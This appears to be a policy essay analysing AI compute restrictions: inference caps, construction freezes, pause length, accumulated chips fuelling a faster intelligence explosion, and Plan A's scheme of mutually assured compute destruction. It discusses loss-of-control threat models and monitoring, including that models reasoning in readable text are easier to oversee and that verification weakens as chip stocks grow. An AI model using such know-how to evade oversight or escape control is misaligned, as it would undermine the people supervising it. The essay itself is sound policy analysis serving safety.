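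*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Companies already use the technology behind fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. Domestic rules for companies don't have to meet that standard, but an international treaty might have to.

A capacity cap also restrains harms that grow with the number of agents, such as fraud and job losses, even if no company trains a better model. Requiring companies to use all their computing power for customers would give customers two thirds more computing power on the first day. If a model already on sale turned out to be dangerous, a limit on research would not reduce its use. The government could tax the model's use or order the company to withdraw it, but only after recognizing the danger.

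A government could combine a freeze with the 70/25 rule. In the running example, capability research would stay at 5 units, or 10 with spillover, and customers would have 70. Compared with a freeze alone, this would restrict research much more and give customers slightly more computing power. But the government would still need auditors inside the companies, and after two years customers would pay 2.3 to 5.4 times as much for computing power as they would without any limit.

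## What happens when the limit ends

Any of these restrictions could end sooner than its supporters plan, if a new government repeals it or one side leaves a treaty. The danger would then depend on what had built up in the meantime. Companies would have better algorithms and chip designs that they hadn't been able to use, and they could switch chips from serving customers to research as soon as the restriction ended.

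A construction freeze builds up a backlog of unused chip designs, because there are no new data centers to put the chips in, but not of unused algorithms, which companies can use as soon as they find them. A training ban that lets construction continue also builds up a stock of installed chips, since every new data center serves customers for now and could run research later. The minimum shares for customers that the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 would have a similar effect.

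### Why a short pause may gain no time

Preparing for a danger is most useful shortly before it arrives, in a period felipecalerof calls a critical window. For loss of control of a model, the window is when researchers can experiment on models almost as capable as the dangerous ones. On this view, a restriction is valuable if it adds useful time inside the window.

A six-month pause on large training runs, which the Future of Life Institute called for after the release of GPT-4, may not lengthen the critical window. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so companies can afford much larger runs when it ends and advance faster than they otherwise would. If they reach the critical window while catching up, they pass through it more quickly than if nobody had paused.

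Suppose the effective computation companies can put into a model grows 7.5-fold a year, 2.5-fold from chips and threefold from algorithms, and the window runs from 50 to 400 times today's level. Without a pause, companies enter the window after 23 months and spend about 12 months in it. If a government bans larger runs for two years from today, and companies then take six months to catch up completely, they spend about 7 months in the window and leave it on the same date as they would have without the ban. If the two-year ban instead starts when they enter the window, they spend about 26 months in it.

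felipecalerof doesn't expect companies to catch up completely. They would also need longer after a construction freeze, because they would have to build the data centers first.

A longer restriction helps if it is still in force when companies pass through the window and if people use the time to prepare. Nobody knows in advance where the window is, so felipecalerof prefers limits that let progress continue slowly and that a regulator can tighten as evidence of danger appears. A complete pause could still be right if the danger would come without warning, or if preparation would take more time than a slowdown could provide.

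But longer restrictions are harder to enforce. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, so more countries and companies can do it, and each would gain more by cheating. A government could avoid the catch-up entirely by keeping the limit until progress reached physical limits, but that might take a very long time.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

The argument most favorable to limiting inference is that installed chips could speed up an intelligence explosion, in which automated AI research keeps accelerating by itself. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares these chips to flammable wood stacked near a fire. If governments pause this research while data centers keep growing, and the pause then collapses, the explosion would be much faster. Preventing the new data centers would remove that danger, even though they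 would only have served customers during the pause.

In the running example, suppose a government bans training and AI research for two years and the ban then ends. The table compares a country that kept building data centers with one that froze construction. Efficiency has risen ninefold in both.

| When the research ban ends | Building continued | Building frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Total units of computing power | 625 | 100 |
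| Work they can do, in units at the start | 5,625 | 900 |
| Units for research, if customers keep 60 percent | 250 | 40 |
| Time for an advance that takes a year on the frozen stock | 3 to 5 months | 12 months |

A research ban would probably make the efficiency gain smaller, but the first country would still have 6.25 times as much computing power. The last row uses two guesses about how much that speeds up research. Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Speaking to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, guessed about three times as fast. At those rates, 6.25 times the computing power makes research 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast.

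The 250 units for research are no more than companies would have had without the ban. But their models would still be two years behind, so the companies would pass through the next levels of capability with over six times the computing power they would otherwise have had at that stage. People would have less time to notice problems.

Companies might not be able to use the whole stock of chips for research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million operating worldwide. They would have to rent or buy the rest. Kokotajlo would also limit the bandwidth between chips in data centers that serve customers, which would make it harder to train models on those chips but not to run research agents on them.

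### Why Plan A keeps building

Davidson is criticizing Plan A. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out this plan in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

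Both governments would declare their chips and let foreign inspectors monitor them. Training would stop at first and later resume in data centers where companies published all their research activity. Meanwhile, as Davidson reads the plan, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, defends this growth. AI is meant to become somewhat more capable during the slowdown so that it can help with safety research. Better algorithms could also make it more capable, but they would leak to secret projects, whereas inspectors can monitor and guard chips. Extra chips also let companies choose safer but less efficient methods. For example, a model that reasons in readable text is easier to monitor than one that reasons in internal numbers, so the countries could ban the second kind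 and make up the lost performance with more chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) adds reasons not to wait indefinitely. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Inspectors might find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a country that used the remaining 1.5 percent for a secret project could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. In the running example, 1.5 hidden units would be 1.5 percent of a stock frozen at 100 units, but only 0.24 percent of a stock of 625. Building more legal data centers therefore makes it harder for a cheater to get ahead.

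In the plan's supplement on its assumptions, Larsen says that expanding data centers is a good idea only if three conditions all hold. Scaling up quickly must bring large benefits, as it would if secret projects are a serious threat. Inspectors must be able to verify reliably what the data centers are doing. And if the deal fails, the two sides must be able to count on the new chips being destroyed.

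The second condition looks achievable but isn't met yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that governments could probably verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years with a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a shared data center that both sides trusted. Growth makes verification harder, because the same amount of cheating becomes a smaller share of the total. To rule out one secret unit, inspectors have to account for 99 percent of 100 units but 99.84 percent of 625.

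### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the accumulated chips. The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, which it couldn't defend against China, and China would put its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its data centers as it left so that its rival couldn't seize them. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

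Each country would keep a protected reserve of chips in proportion to what it had before the deal. Davidson puts the United States' share of these reserves at 80 percent and China's at 8 percent. Kokotajlo describes the arrangement as a fail-safe that Plan A could do without, though at greater risk.

Davidson doubts that destruction would work in time. On the higher estimate of how much chips speed up research, an explosion that would have taken a year takes about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Taking a few days to detect a violation and decide what to do could then be too slow. On Kokotajlo's lower guess, the same explosion takes about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040, so destruction would be feasible for much longer.

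A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong disputed the fastest figures for another reason. More chips don't speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. Researchers could avoid some of these waits, but to fit a year's progress into a day they would have to avoid practically all of them at once. This objection seems right for the 2040 figure, but much weaker against the speedup of two or three times in the running example.

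Davidson's greater worry is that a government wouldn't carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. This plan depends on China destroying American data centers after a violation, and the same fear would discourage it from doing so. China would lose its own data centers, while the United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere. To prevent a quick recovery, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

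Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but governments that distrust AI enough to sign the deal would probably be reluctant to let it control bombs. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related complaint that the plan describes the stalemate over chips in detail but includes no decision procedures.

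Davidson leans toward the alternative, which is to stop building data centers and chip factories first and let AI improve slowly through better software. Software is more likely to leak, and some of the improvements might make models harder to monitor. But a government that starts this way can add chips later if it needs them, while one that starts by building would have to destroy valuable data centers to change course.

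### How long rebuilding would take

After a pause, a freeze restrains research only until the industry has rebuilt its capacity. In the running example, how long this takes depends on how fast companies can add chips again.

| Growth after the freeze | Time from 100 to 625 units |
|---|---|
| 60 units a year, as in the year before the freeze | Almost 9 years |
| 2.5-fold a year, as before | 2 years |
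| 375 units a year, as in the second year without a freeze | 17 months |
| 4-fold a year | 16 months |

Chips might be the easiest part to replace. Epoch AI assumed that chips start running about three months after they are sold, so it estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were operating. If a construction freeze left chip factories running, companies that expected it to end soon could buy chips in advance and stockpile them.

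Electricity and buildings would take longer. If the new chips did 50 percent more computation per watt than the old ones, roughly the gain from the H100 to the B200, the missing 525 units would need three and a half times the power the frozen sites already used. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of the country's average generating capacity. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated the need at 50 gigawatts or more by 2028 and listed regulation, supply chains, finance and labor among the obstacles.

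Utilities could keep building power plants during a freeze on data centers, but they would have less reason to. Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that a much larger buildout would also require more factories for copper wire, turbines, transformers and switchgear. Few companies would invest in those factories while their customers weren't allowed to build. Large data center projects can take several years even in a boom, so two to three years seems a reasonable guess for the recovery from a two-year freeze.

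A known end date would shorten the recovery. Companies could obtain permits, reserve electricity and order transformers during the second year, then start building the day the limit ends. An open-ended freeze such as S. 4214 would make this preparation riskier, so the recovery would probably be slower.

Weaker demand could also slow the development of better chips. felipecalerof argues that chipmakers improve their products largely through practice and large-scale production, so several years of lower sales would mean fewer new designs are ready when the limit ends. felipecalerof's example is a five-year cap on R&D compute; a six-month pause would be too short to have this effect. Unmet demand from customers might keep chip sales high anyway under an R&D cap, but it can't do so in the same way under a construction freeze, because nobody has room to install the chips.

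The effect on chip design would therefore be stronger under a construction freeze, especially one with an export ban like S. 4214's. Without the ban, chipmakers could sell to foreign data centers and keep improving their chips. felipecalerof is not confident about any of this, since it depends on how the companies adjust their spending plans.

### Whether the pause is likely to last

The danger from accumulated chips grows with the length of the pause. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be 6 times as large after two years, about 100 times after five and nearly 10,000 times after ten. By the same two estimates, research that resumed after five years would run 9 to 25 times as fast as on the original stock. A few extra months of warning might not justify freezing construction during a two-year pause, given what customers would lose. The case for a freeze is much stronger for a pause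 of five or ten years that might suddenly collapse.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would fail or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, or 12 percent over two years and 28 percent over five. A pause with a fixed end date, by contrast, is certain to end, so companies can plan to move their chips to research on that day.

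How much the chips matter also depends on what would have happened without a pause. Davidson considers a case where an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, so making it faster adds little risk. If the risk is instead 10 percent, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, building up chips during a pause could cause what the pause was meant to prevent. People who think research depends heavily on experiments therefore have more reason to worry about accumulated chips, if they also expect the pause to fail.

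*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one author's odds of a "great future" as 95 percent with a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50 percent with a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh caps on computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and the 95 percent assumes that the governments do what the plan asks. Still, they show that someone who prefers to keep building can think a crude cap is much better than nothing. The author also warns that a badly run pause could use up political support and leave the world worse off.

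S. 4214 would provide only part of what Davidson has in mind. It would stop new data centers but would not restrict chip factories or software development. Apart from its export limits, it would also apply only to the United States. If China kept building during a joint pause on research while the United States did not, China could have more chips when the pause ended. The argument about accumulated chips therefore supports a freeze by all the leading countries much more strongly than a freeze by one.
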